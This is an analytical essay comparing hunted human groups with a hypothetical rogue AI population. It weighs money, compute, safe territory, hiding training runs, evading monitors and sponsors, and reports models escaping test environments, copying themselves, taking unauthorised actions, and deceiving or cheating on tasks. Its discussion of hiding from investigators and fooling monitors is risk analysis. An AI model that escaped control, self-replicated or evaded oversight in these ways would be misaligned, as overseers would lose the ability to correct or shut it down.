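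Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, explains that leaders have to delegate to members who often want something different. People recruited for their skill at violence tend to want more of it, and a cell in hiding knows little about the political effects of its attacks. Leaders therefore issue instructions and demand reports, and even expense claims, any of which may lead the police to the group. In Shapiro's model, the leader knows the best target, but telling the attacker about it makes discovery more likely, so the leader sometimes does better to say nothing and accept a worse attack.

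Shapiro's evidence, which includes 108 memoirs from 40 groups, is about money and violence. Secrecy should hamper engineering even more, because people designing parts that have to fit together need to talk constantly. Suppose each pair of people in regular contact adds a 0.1% chance a year that the police find the project. The figure is invented, but the risk would grow quickly with size because each new person can add several pairs.

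| Organisation | Pairs in contact | Chance of discovery in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 10 | 45 | 4% |
| Ten separate cells of 10, linked in a chain | 459 | 37% |
| One team of 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

Splitting a hundred people into cells makes the project much safer, but an engineer may not be able to get an answer from another cell. States have this problem too. One person told Reuters that the teams on China's chip project are kept apart and don't know what the others are doing. The American atomic bomb project also divided its work, but it could put the bomb's designers together in a guarded town in New Mexico and let them talk. A hunted group can do this only if it has a safe place for its engineers.

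The trade-off is not always so strict. Between 1976 and 1979 the IRA moved its military operations into small cells and set up an internal security squad, and it became both safer and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to the IRA's adoption of new "organizational technology" and says such adoption is rare. Marone questions what the term covers and whether such adoption really is rare.

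Shapiro regards al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before 2001 as "the exception that proves the rule", according to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015). The group could organize the September 11 attacks because it had a level of security there that later groups have lacked. That security did not give it advanced weapons, and the need for secrecy does not explain why its biological work failed. Leitenberg describes the man in charge of that work as unqualified, with experience running blood and urine tests for the Malaysian army, and says he achieved nothing.

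### Short lives and lost experience

Pursuit also destroys experience a group has already gained. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) compares a terrorist organisation's accumulated capacity to pollution, which a government can control through occasional cleanups and continual limits on new pollution.

Arrests, deaths and desertion could keep a group's skill permanently low. Suppose a group gains ten units of skill a year and loses a fixed share of its total to these causes. If it loses 10% a year, its skill levels off at 100 units, but if it loses 50%, its skill levels off at 20, however long the group survives.

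A group's lifespan is therefore a poor explanation by itself. The FARC lasted more than 50 years and the IRA improved its mortars for 24, both longer than many states have taken to develop a nuclear weapon. How long the same engineers can keep working on the same problem seems to matter more.

### The moving frontier

A group that does keep its engineers may still fall behind, because everyone else is improving too. If a group improves by a fraction g each year and the frontier by f, and they start level, then after t years the frontier is ahead by a factor of

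((1 + f)/(1 + g))ᵗ

Suppose that a group starts level with the frontier, then improves by 5% a year while the frontier improves by 10%. After 20 years, the group's capability would have grown 2.7-fold and the frontier's 6.7-fold. The frontier would then be about two and a half times as capable as the group, even though the group's members would have seen progress every year.

Fighter aircraft give some idea of how fast the frontier can move. According to Gilli and Gilli, the American F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million, a doubling about every four and a half years. Lines of code measure the complexity that an imitator has to master, though not the aircraft's performance.

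Submarines show the effect over a longer period. The best submarine that drug traffickers are known to have built, in 2010, was a huge advance on their craft of 1993, but it could dive only about as deep as the one the US Navy bought from the inventor John Holland in 1900.

Continuing advances in technology hurt groups that develop their own far more than groups that buy it. Islamic State's drones, for example, improved whenever manufacturers released a better model. These advances also can't explain why no non-state group has copied older weapons such as the atomic bomb of 1945, since that design hasn't changed in eighty years.

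### Groups that did not need it

Most groups may never have tried to acquire state-level technology, because cheap weapons were enough for their aims. The Taliban won a war with rifles and homemade bombs. Traffickers make money using boats that cannot fully submerge, and ransomware groups make money by exploiting software flaws that others have already published. Leitenberg thinks that Hezbollah and Hamas, which are strong and well organised, will presumably not pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

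Lack of need explains much of why non-state groups haven't acquired advanced weapons, but it doesn't explain the failures of groups that badly wanted them. Aum Shinrikyo looked for uranium, al-Qaeda's leader met nuclear scientists, and the IRA and the Tamil Tigers spent years trying to get modern anti-aircraft missiles. Also, a group that says it doesn't need a weapon may say so because it knows it can't get one.

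If non-state groups lack state-level technology largely because they haven't needed it, the absence of successes is weaker evidence of a real barrier than it looks. Suppose only five groups have ever made a serious attempt, and all five failed. That would still be consistent, at the usual 5% threshold, with a success rate as high as 45%. The case for a real barrier therefore depends mostly on the other explanations.

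### Private companies that succeeded

Lawful companies are the strongest evidence that such work doesn't require a state. SpaceX, an American company founded in 2002, put a rocket of its own design into orbit in 2008, on its fourth attempt. Developing that rocket cost about $90 million, less than a tenth of Aum Shinrikyo's assets. By 2017 SpaceX was reusing boosters that had landed upright, which no government had done. No government laboratory can match what two other companies, ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, produce.

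SpaceX could advertise for engineers and hire them from established aerospace firms. It could sue a supplier who cheated it, test noisy engines in Texas for years, and fail three times in public without anyone raiding its workshops. A hunted group can do none of this. Pursuit is a common cause behind several of the explanations above, because it makes a visible factory dangerous, drives away suppliers and experts, and breaks up teams.

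These companies had help from states, however. SpaceX won a large NASA contract two years before it reached orbit, and Taiwan's government helped found TSMC. So hunted groups may have fallen short because they lacked a state's help, rather than because they were being pursued.

Two cases suggest that the main barrier is being hunted and shut out of markets, rather than being a private organisation. The West German company OTRAG was a lawful private business that launched test rockets from Zaire in 1977 and 1978. After the Soviet Union and other governments objected, Zaire made the company leave in 1979, and it never reached orbit. Its technology might have failed anyway, but losing the launch site hurt its chances. Holland's boats came close to the state of the art without help from a state, in a country that left him alone.

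### Which obstacles would be enough alone

The table gives a judgement on whether each obstacle would stop a rich, hunted group if it faced no other.

| Obstacle | Nuclear weapon | Combat jet | Advanced chips | Orbital rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plants and tests that pursuers can see | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled supplies | Probably | Probably | Yes | Uncertain |
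| Accumulated skill | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Any one of several obstacles would stop a non-state group from making advanced chips, so removing just one would not help. A nuclear weapon is less far out of reach, because the richest groups could pay for a modest programme. But such a programme depends mainly on material that governments guard and on plants that they can bomb. Leitenberg judges a nuclear weapon the least likely of the weapons he reviews. He consulted four or five experts with high security clearances, and all agreed that a small group would find a bomb difficult to make even if it already had the material.

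The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency would not be enough on its own to keep groups from reaching state-level technology, because groups with safe territory have less need for secrecy. Short lifespans and a lack of need for such technology describe past groups more than they constrain future ones. Some groups have lasted for half a century, and a new leader can quickly decide that the group needs something more ambitious, as Asahara did.

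## Which of these limits would bind a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population would escape some of the limits on cartels and cults. It could copy its workers, for example, and police could not imprison them. But it would still need money and computers, and it would have a few weaknesses that human groups don't.

How much a limit matters depends on what the population is trying to do. Keeping a few hundred copies running is a modest aim, comparable to keeping a few smuggling boats at sea. Building a model better than anyone else's is more like building a combat jet. The table gives a judgement for each aim.

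| Limit | Keeping copies running | Building a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Weakens | Holds |
| Physical plant | Weakens | Holds |
| Safe territory | Weakens | Holds |
| Tacit knowledge | Mostly disappears | Weakens |
| Recruitment | Mostly disappears | Weakens |
| Trust | Weakens | Weakens |
| Fear of arrest | Disappears, except for human helpers | Disappears, except for human helpers |
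| Loss of experienced members | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Secrecy against scale | Weakens | Holds |

### What AI agents could do in 2026

The advantages of software help agents little if they lack the skill to use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. When the work was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

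A population in hiding would need those weaker skills. An agent can run a program it has written, see the error and try again, but it may learn that a disguise has failed only when somebody shuts it down. Quick feedback also distinguished human groups' successful projects from their failures, so agents may stay weak at hiding for longer than at engineering.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The finding covers agents on a company's own machines, which the company can inspect and switch off. Agents scattered across other people's computers would be harder to find, but they would first have to get onto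 those computers and then pay for their own running costs.

Findings like these go out of date quickly. In January, METR (2026) noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months. Length here means how much human labour a task would otherwise take, and METR warned against reading it as the time an agent can work independently. An agent that can do a week's programming therefore cannot necessarily evade investigators for a week.

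In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first publicly verified case of its kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by a British government institute. The testers had given the model internet access, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. The test is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary customers could get the model to do, but a rogue population would also lack those safeguards.

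In October, for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR drew on much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also judged the risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

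If the risk was low mainly because agents lacked skill, it may not stay low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Evaluators could therefore fail to notice when agents become able to survive on their own.

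### Money

Guerrillas can go home and farm between campaigns, but each running copy of an AI costs money every hour. The population could reduce this expense by stopping some copies and keeping the model file in storage, which costs almost nothing, but a stored copy earns no money and cannot restart itself.

Suppose again that a chip rents for $1 an hour and that an agent on it can earn $1.10. Out of 1,000 copies, about 910 have to do paid work full-time to cover the rent on all 1,000 chips. That leaves about 90 to improve the software, watch for pursuers or look for new customers. If each agent could earn $5 an hour, 200 could cover the rent and 800 would be free for other tasks.

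A rogue AI population that did not improve would probably earn less over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the price of the population's work fell 9-fold in a year, a job that paid $1.10 this year would pay about 12 cents next year. Chip rents would have to fall just as fast for the population to break even, but much of the fall in running costs comes from better models rather than cheaper chips.

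Anyone can download open-weight models, so a rogue AI population could keep its earnings up by adopting each new release, much as Islamic State got a better drone whenever a manufacturer brought one out. Covino and colleagues expect attacks by AI agents to become harder to detect and trace as open-weight models improve.

Crime might pay better than freelance work, but even very successful crime would buy little compute by the AI industry's standards. Ransomware groups collected perhaps $900 million in total in 2025. At $1 per chip per hour, that would rent about 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s. A rogue AI population that collected every ransomware payment could therefore rent about 0.7%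 of the world's AI computing power.

A single leading company spends far more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of the company's actions that includes $500 billion in compute deals, which its chief executive defended as ordinary business. That is more than 500 times the ransoms paid worldwide in 2025. A shortage of money therefore need not prevent a small AI population from surviving, but it would prevent that population from matching the leading companies' spending.

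### Compute in place of factories

The agents' nearest equivalent to a factory is a data centre. But the experimental AI worm ran on a single graphics chip, so a population could divide its hardware into units as small as one computer. Losing any one of them would hardly matter, and would be a smaller setback than losing a submarine yard in a mangrove swamp is for the group that built it.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if all five screened their customers perfectly, others would still hold the remaining 29%, equivalent to more than four million H100s. A population of a few thousand AI copies would have plenty of places to rent or steal compute.

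Training a frontier model is a different matter. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, the most of any known run when it compiled the figure. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would then take

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² seconds

on one chip, or about 100 days on 145,000 chips. At $1 per chip per hour it would cost about $350 million.

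A population with the income of the whole ransomware industry could pay that. Finding 145,000 chips would be harder. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists is one in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and draws 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 145,000 chips would need about 230 megawatts. The electricity company, the landlord and the owner of the chips would all know somebody was running a very large project at the site.

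A rogue AI population could not avoid this limit by making its own chips, since even China has struggled to do so. It would depend on suppliers for as long as it existed, and governments could tighten controls on those suppliers once they discovered the population.

### The share of the world's compute

The amount of compute that counts as large also keeps rising. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a population multiplies its own compute by g each year, then after t years its size relative to yearly sales has changed by a factor of

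(g/2.5)ᵗ

If a population keeps its compute constant (g = 1), its relative size falls to 40% of the starting level after one year and 16% after two.

| Population's compute each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Doubles | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Triples | 120% | 144% | 173% |

If chip sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of chips eventually grows at that rate too, so the population's share of all AI compute shrinks about as fast. The rate may not stay steady. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 and finds some signs of further slowing, though these are not statistically significant. Slower growth would make it easier for a population to keep up.

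Sales that grow 2.5-fold a year grow about 8% a month. If customers paid the agents monthly and the agents spent their whole 10% profit on renting more chips, their compute would grow 3.1-fold a year, slightly faster than sales. But if pursuers shut down 5% of the copies every month, compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year, slower than sales. Spending all the profit on chips would also leave no money for research.

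Training is further out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A compute budget that matched the frontier and then stayed constant would fall to 20% of it after one year and 4% after two. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

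Compute is only part of what makes a model better, and the leading companies are using AI to speed up their research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. A rogue population could also use AI for research, but on far fewer chips.

### Safe territory

For a rogue AI agent, safe territory is any computer whose owner does not monitor it closely or will not cooperate with the police. Copies can run in dozens of countries at once, so an army would have no single stronghold like Mosul to retake, and investigators would need a separate legal order in each country. This dispersal helps most with survival, because a small group of copies needs little from any one machine.

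For a long training run, a rogue AI population would need to keep control of thousands of chips for months. A raid would do less damage than the one that ended work on the $10 million submarine at Facatativá, because training programs regularly save their progress and can resume elsewhere from the last save. But the population would still have to find another 145,000 chips.

### Skill, recruits and lost experts

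Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist working on bacteria and could not find anyone better qualified. A rogue AI population would not have this problem with any skill its model already had. If one copy can do a job, any new copy can do it immediately, without the years of shared practice that people need. The population can run as many of these copies as its compute allows.

Losing copies would not erode this skill either, the way arrests and desertion erode a human group's. If a population backs up everything it has learned, it loses almost nothing, and its skill can keep improving as long as there is more to learn.

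New lessons do not spread quite so easily. Using a model does not change its weights, so what one copy learns stays with that copy until it writes a note for the others or somebody trains the model further. A note can reach every copy within minutes, but it conveys only what that copy managed to put into words. Further training can convey more and costs far less than building a new model, but it can also damage other abilities, so the population would need to test the result before passing it on.

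Skills that the model never learned are a harder problem for a rogue AI population. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies tend to overrate their own secrets, but the redactions suggest that some of the knowledge needed at the frontier is not on the public internet, where an open-weight model could have learned it.

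However, according to the critic's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Agents running a stolen copy of such a model would start with more research skill than any cartel has hired. But they would lack the company's data, its tools and the people who lead the other 74% of tasks.

Recruitment would still matter for jobs that require a body, such as installing hardware or appearing in person to open a bank account. Conti hired developers online who did not know they were working for criminals, and an AI population could do much the same.

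### Trust and fear of arrest

Leaders of clandestine groups must rely on members who may steal, talk to the police or have different goals. Copies of one model start with the same training and have no salaries to dispute. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that the runaway agents of summer 2026 coordinated in swarms, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for others. Their post marks the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a reason to choose the most dramatic description. The agents also mostly cooperated to cheat on tasks, which is easier than running a business together for years.

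Copies of the same AI could still mislead each other about their progress. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists exaggerated their progress because they feared their leader. Agents might send each other false reports even without fear, because their training had rewarded work that looked finished. A population of such agents could spend months building on false results.

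Outsiders could exploit the same openness between copies. A pursuer might send a message that seems to come from another copy, or plant instructions in a web page that a copy is likely to read. Digital signatures can confirm which copy sent a message, but not whether someone had already misled that copy.

Fear of the police disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI copy, and shutting one copy down might not deter the others. The population's human helpers would be easier to frighten. Anyone who rented it servers, moved its money or let it use their name could go to prison, and a prosecutor could offer them a lighter sentence in exchange for passwords.

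### The same flaw in every copy

Investigators who captured a single copy of a rogue AI could learn more from it than from any arrested smuggler. They could read its stored notes, run it thousands of times in a sealed network, and test each countermeasure on it before deploying it. This would let them do in private the kind of trial and error that the IRA needed to work out why its bombs had stopped going off.

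Suppose a countermeasure has a 50% chance of working against any one type of agent. If ten populations are of ten unrelated types, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If one population consists of a million identical copies, the chance that it stops every copy is still 50%. Extra copies protect against accidents and individual shutdowns, but they do little against a flaw they all share.

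A rogue AI population could respond much faster than any insurgent army by sending every surviving copy a fix. But pursuers who took over the channel for sending fixes could use it to send something harmful to every copy at once.

The agents could instead run on several models. They would then share fewer weaknesses, but copying would be less useful because training that improves one model does not simply transfer to another. Copies of different models might also have less reason to cooperate.

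### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes an escaped AI as "just another AI startup with additional burdens" and argues that its three main tasks interfere with each other. It has to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself to gain some advantage over them, and accumulate money, allies and computing power. A large training run would make it easier to find. Gathering resources would also make it more visible, and would take effort away from self-improvement. Turchin accepts that the AI could plan a separate period for each task, but this would take time, and competing AI projects would keep advancing.

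A rogue AI population can do some of these tasks at once, although Turchin calls them mutually exclusive. It can earn money while hiding by doing freelance programming under false names. It can also improve somewhat without a training run by switching to a newer published model. The tasks seriously conflict when the population tries to surpass every published model, because it then has to gather enough compute to train its own without being noticed.

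A reader replied to Turchin that secret training is not difficult, since outsiders don't know the details of training runs at small companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin agreed but said that data centre operators presumably know who their customers are. Both companies keep their methods secret, but investors, suppliers and journalists know they exist and no government is trying to close them, so these examples don't show that a company could hide its existence.

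A rogue AI population would have to hide that it was the customer. Islamic State's drone buyer hid his identity by inventing company directors, but he was spending only thousands of dollars at a time. A company renting out $350 million of computing power is likely to ask more questions and to want to meet a representative.

Small populations are much easier to hide than large ones. At the ratio used above, 1,000 chips need about 1.6 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's, so 1.6 megawatts would not stand out, though a 230-megawatt site would. Agents could try to split a training run among many small sites, as developers have already done with smaller models. But the chips have to keep exchanging results, which is slower over long distances and creates more network traffic that someone could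 notice.

Coordination should be less risky for AI agents than for people, because copies can exchange encrypted messages without travelling or meeting. The agents of summer 2026 made little use of this. They left messages on a public wiki, where volunteers found them, though the agents may have had no particular reason to hide.

Escape would also remove one of the best ways of catching rogue agents, because nobody would be reading their reasoning once they ran on machines they controlled. METR describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A company could read a model's plans in this way because the most advanced models at the time relied on written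 reasoning for hard tasks.

### Who might sponsor a population

A sponsor could provide the money, chips and shelter that a rogue AI population would find hardest to get. Turchin thinks the most dangerous rival to a rogue AI is an AI that pretends to be loyal and makes a pact with the owner of an AI company, in which each helps the other gain power. It could then train openly on the company's machines. This scenario is speculative. Turchin's warning signs include billionaires saying publicly that superintelligence is good and the risks are acceptable, but people who sell AI would probably say that even without such a pact.

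A government might find a rogue AI population useful against its rivals, especially if it could deny any connection. It could help without supplying anything. Russia helped ransomware groups mainly by leaving them alone, and a state could similarly help AI agents by ignoring foreign requests to switch off their servers. A criminal gang might pay for the population's compute in return for a share of its income. Individual sympathisers could also lend their own computers, although supporting even the small population in the earlier example would take 1,000 sympathisers with one suitable chip each.

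Any of these sponsors would risk losing control of the AI population it had helped, as India lost control of the Tamil Tigers. The United States tried to buy back the Stinger missiles it had supplied, but a government could not recover a powerful model this way because the agents could keep a copy.

Whether a sponsored population is still ownerless depends on how much of it the sponsor can shut down. If a billionaire pays for all the chips and can switch them off, the agents belong to the billionaire, even if they have private aims of their own. If a state only declines to act against the agents, they remain ownerless. Many arrangements would fall in between. A sponsor that provides 30% of a population's compute can shrink the population by withdrawing that compute but cannot end it. One that provides 95% probably has a lot of influence, though not necessarily control.

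A population that reached the frontier in a sponsor's data centre would therefore be poor evidence of what ownerless agents can do, just as the Houthis' missiles are poor evidence of what a hunted group can design alone. It would also be easier to pressure, because its pursuers could threaten the sponsor with sanctions, prosecution or an attack on the data centre.

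## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

The history of hunted groups supports two arguments about rogue AI, one reassuring and one worrying. The reassuring argument has three premises:

1. A rogue AI population would resemble hunted groups in the respects that mattered to their technology.
2. No such group has reached the frontier without a state's help.
3. The reasons they fell short would still apply to software agents.

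If all three are true, a rogue AI population would probably stay behind the best AI that companies and governments have.

The argument for worry uses other facts from the same history. Some hunted groups kept changing their methods and survived for decades, and the FARC lasted more than 50 years. They also did great harm with modest tools, as the Taliban did with homemade bombs. A rogue AI population might do the same.

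Both conclusions can be true, because the first is about catching up and the second is about survival and harm. A population could do serious harm without being near the frontier, because an attacker only has to beat its target's defences, which are often poor. Ransomware groups make most of their money from flaws that others have already published. An AI population two years behind the frontier could still do a lot of damage to a hospital whose software is three years out of date.

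### The debate that followed Segerie's post

On 31 May 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, which compared self-replicating AI to an endemic virus. Segerie expected the first versions to be "very dumb" and thought people could probably stop them. But Segerie argued that an AI that could fully adapt to pursuit would be beyond the "point of no return", because too many people would already have the model file and one surviving copy could start the spread again. Segerie put the chance of a gradual loss of control after that at 60%, because the copies best at resisting shutdown would survive and multiply.

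Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought the danger was overrated. Ngo argued in comments under the post, also collected in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, that escaped agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less compute. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do all this. For weaker models, Ngo worried less about escaped copies than about the millions that people would deploy deliberately, including on AI research.

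One reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was that rogue agents would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, more than any human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down. Ngo also thought it would be fairly easy to stop them paying for compute, though hard to stop their crimes. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could lock down compute so easily.

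Greenblatt's point about labour holds when rogue AIs are compared with past organisations. Conti's leaked budget listed 81 people, and 100,000 AI copies would be more than 1,000 times as many workers. But to catch up with the frontier, the copies would have to compete with AI companies, which can run copies of better models on far more chips. Their labour could therefore make them much more dangerous than a ransomware group without bringing them much closer to the frontier.

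Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked on testing models for dangerous abilities, defended the narrower claim that shutting down every rogue AI operation "might be quite tough" (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*). Wijk pointed out that insurgencies and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily. That is often true, but Sri Lanka did destroy the Tamil Tigers. Wijk agreed with Ngo that rogue agents would be unlikely to compete with lawful companies that had many more chips. The two disagreed less than it first appeared, because Ngo was mainly making the reassuring argument and Wijk the worrying one.

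Another commenter on Segerie's post thought that self-replicating AI could be as bad for the digital world as a major solar flare, though it would not necessarily lead to a general loss of control. Banks might fail, and people might come to trust only computers that had been offline since before the event. That would be a disaster even if the agents never improved.

The commenters did disagree about what would happen if AI companies slowed down. Greenblatt's main fear was that people might want to pause AI development because it had become dangerous, and that rogue AIs would then overtake the companies. If the frontier is G times as capable as the population, and the population improves by a fraction g each year while the frontier stands still, it draws level after

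ln G / ln(1 + g)

years. A population one-tenth as capable as the frontier that improved by 50% a year would need about 5.7 years. If it doubled its capability every year, it would need 3.3.

A pause of a year or two would therefore still leave rogue AI agents behind the frontier, unless they started much closer to it. A government that could enforce a pause on companies might also be able to restrict the agents' compute, though companies are easier to police because they have offices and staff. Even if the frontier stopped moving, hunted groups may not catch up, since none has built even an atomic bomb like those of 1945.

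### A scenario for 2026 and what happened

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In this version, a company develops an AI in early 2026 that can replicate without human control. About six months later, somebody releases a capable open-weight model. Some users deploy it carelessly, while others send it out with money and orders to copy itself.

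In the scenario, about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026. About 70% mainly earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to cause destruction. Many still send their earnings to the people who launched them, and the cyberwarfare agents start with state resources, so not all of the copies would count as ownerless. The population reaches about a million in early 2027.

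Some of this has happened. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and colleagues. In one study, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed. By September, Techdirt had counted three major incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them.

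But in October Sourbut still listed full escape as hypothetical. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet. He described this as a future risk, which would be surprising if 100,000 rogue agents were already at large.

| Scenario for 2026 | What had happened by early December |
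|---|---|
| An AI can replicate without human control | Models copied themselves in tests |
| Rogue AIs start spreading after an open-weight release | Agents broke out of companies' test environments |
| About 100,000 copies are running by November | Nobody had reported a lasting population |
| Some rogue AIs meet in online communities | Runaway agents traded answers on an abandoned wiki |

A few hundred quiet copies could have escaped notice, but 3,000 agents trying to cause destruction probably could not have. The scenario was therefore wrong about the number of agents, at least for 2026, though it may only have been too early.

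The predictions in *AI 2027* have held up better. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a scorecard from April 2026, rated 27 of the 53 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The rest were only beginning to show or not yet testable. *AI 2027 Tracker* concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The order looks more like the reverse for self-replication, because models could copy themselves in tests before anyone saw a lasting population of copies.

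How much this should change somebody's mind depends on whether a sufficiently capable open-weight model existed by mid-2026. Suppose somebody thought it 50% likely that large rogue populations would appear within months of such a model's release. If they also saw a 50% chance that the model was out by mid-2026, and a 90% chance that outsiders would notice a large population, then seeing none by December should lower the first estimate to about 35%.

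### Whether a rogue population would be like a hunted group

Starting with some numbers makes it easier to judge the objections to each premise. A reader might give an established rogue AI population with no sponsor a 5% chance of building a model as good as anyone's within five years, and a 50% chance of still running by then. These figures and the adjustments below are only illustrative.

People might not pursue a rogue AI. A commenter on Segerie's post put the chance that humanity would try to shut down all autonomous AIs at about 60%. Agents that paid their bills and broke few laws might seem no worse than an unpleasant company. Suppose that without pursuit the chance of catching up were 10% and the chance of surviving 80%. Weighting the cases with and without pursuit by the commenter's 60% gives about a 7% chance of catching up and a 62% chance of surviving. The chance of catching up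 rises little because freedom from pursuit does not supply money or chips. Aum Shinrikyo faced little pursuit and still failed at its hardest projects.

Hunted groups may also be the wrong comparison, and writers on AI risk have used many others. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with cases from history and nature. The cases include the conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each began with a small Spanish force. The essay deliberately collects cases that ended in serious harm, so it can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens. Other Spanish expeditions failed badly. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

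The conquerors also had better weapons than the people they attacked, while a rogue AI population that started behind the frontier would face pursuers with better AI. The conquerors' example is more relevant to a superintelligence, so it should not change either estimate.

Computer worms are a closer precedent for how a rogue AI might survive. According to CleverHans, a research group's website, the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure across 150 countries in 2017 by exploiting a single flaw. Fixing that flaw was enough to stop its spread, and an ordinary worm does not improve unless somebody rewrites it. The AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* generated a different attack for each machine, so no single fix would stop it.

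Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, suggests in his newsletter *Import AI 467* that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. That might work, but it would put more autonomous agents online. The comparison with worms might justify raising the estimated chance of survival from 50% to 60%, but it gives no reason to raise the estimated chance of catching up, because the experiment was about spreading, not building better models.

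Open-source software is a bigger problem for the reassuring argument. Linux, an operating system that began as a student's hobby and no company owns, runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Nobody has reliably identified the inventor of Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, so someone can invent something new in software while staying hidden. But no government was hunting either project, and large companies pay many of the people who work on Linux. Both projects also needed programmers far more than hardware. These examples might raise the chance of catching up from 5% to 6%.

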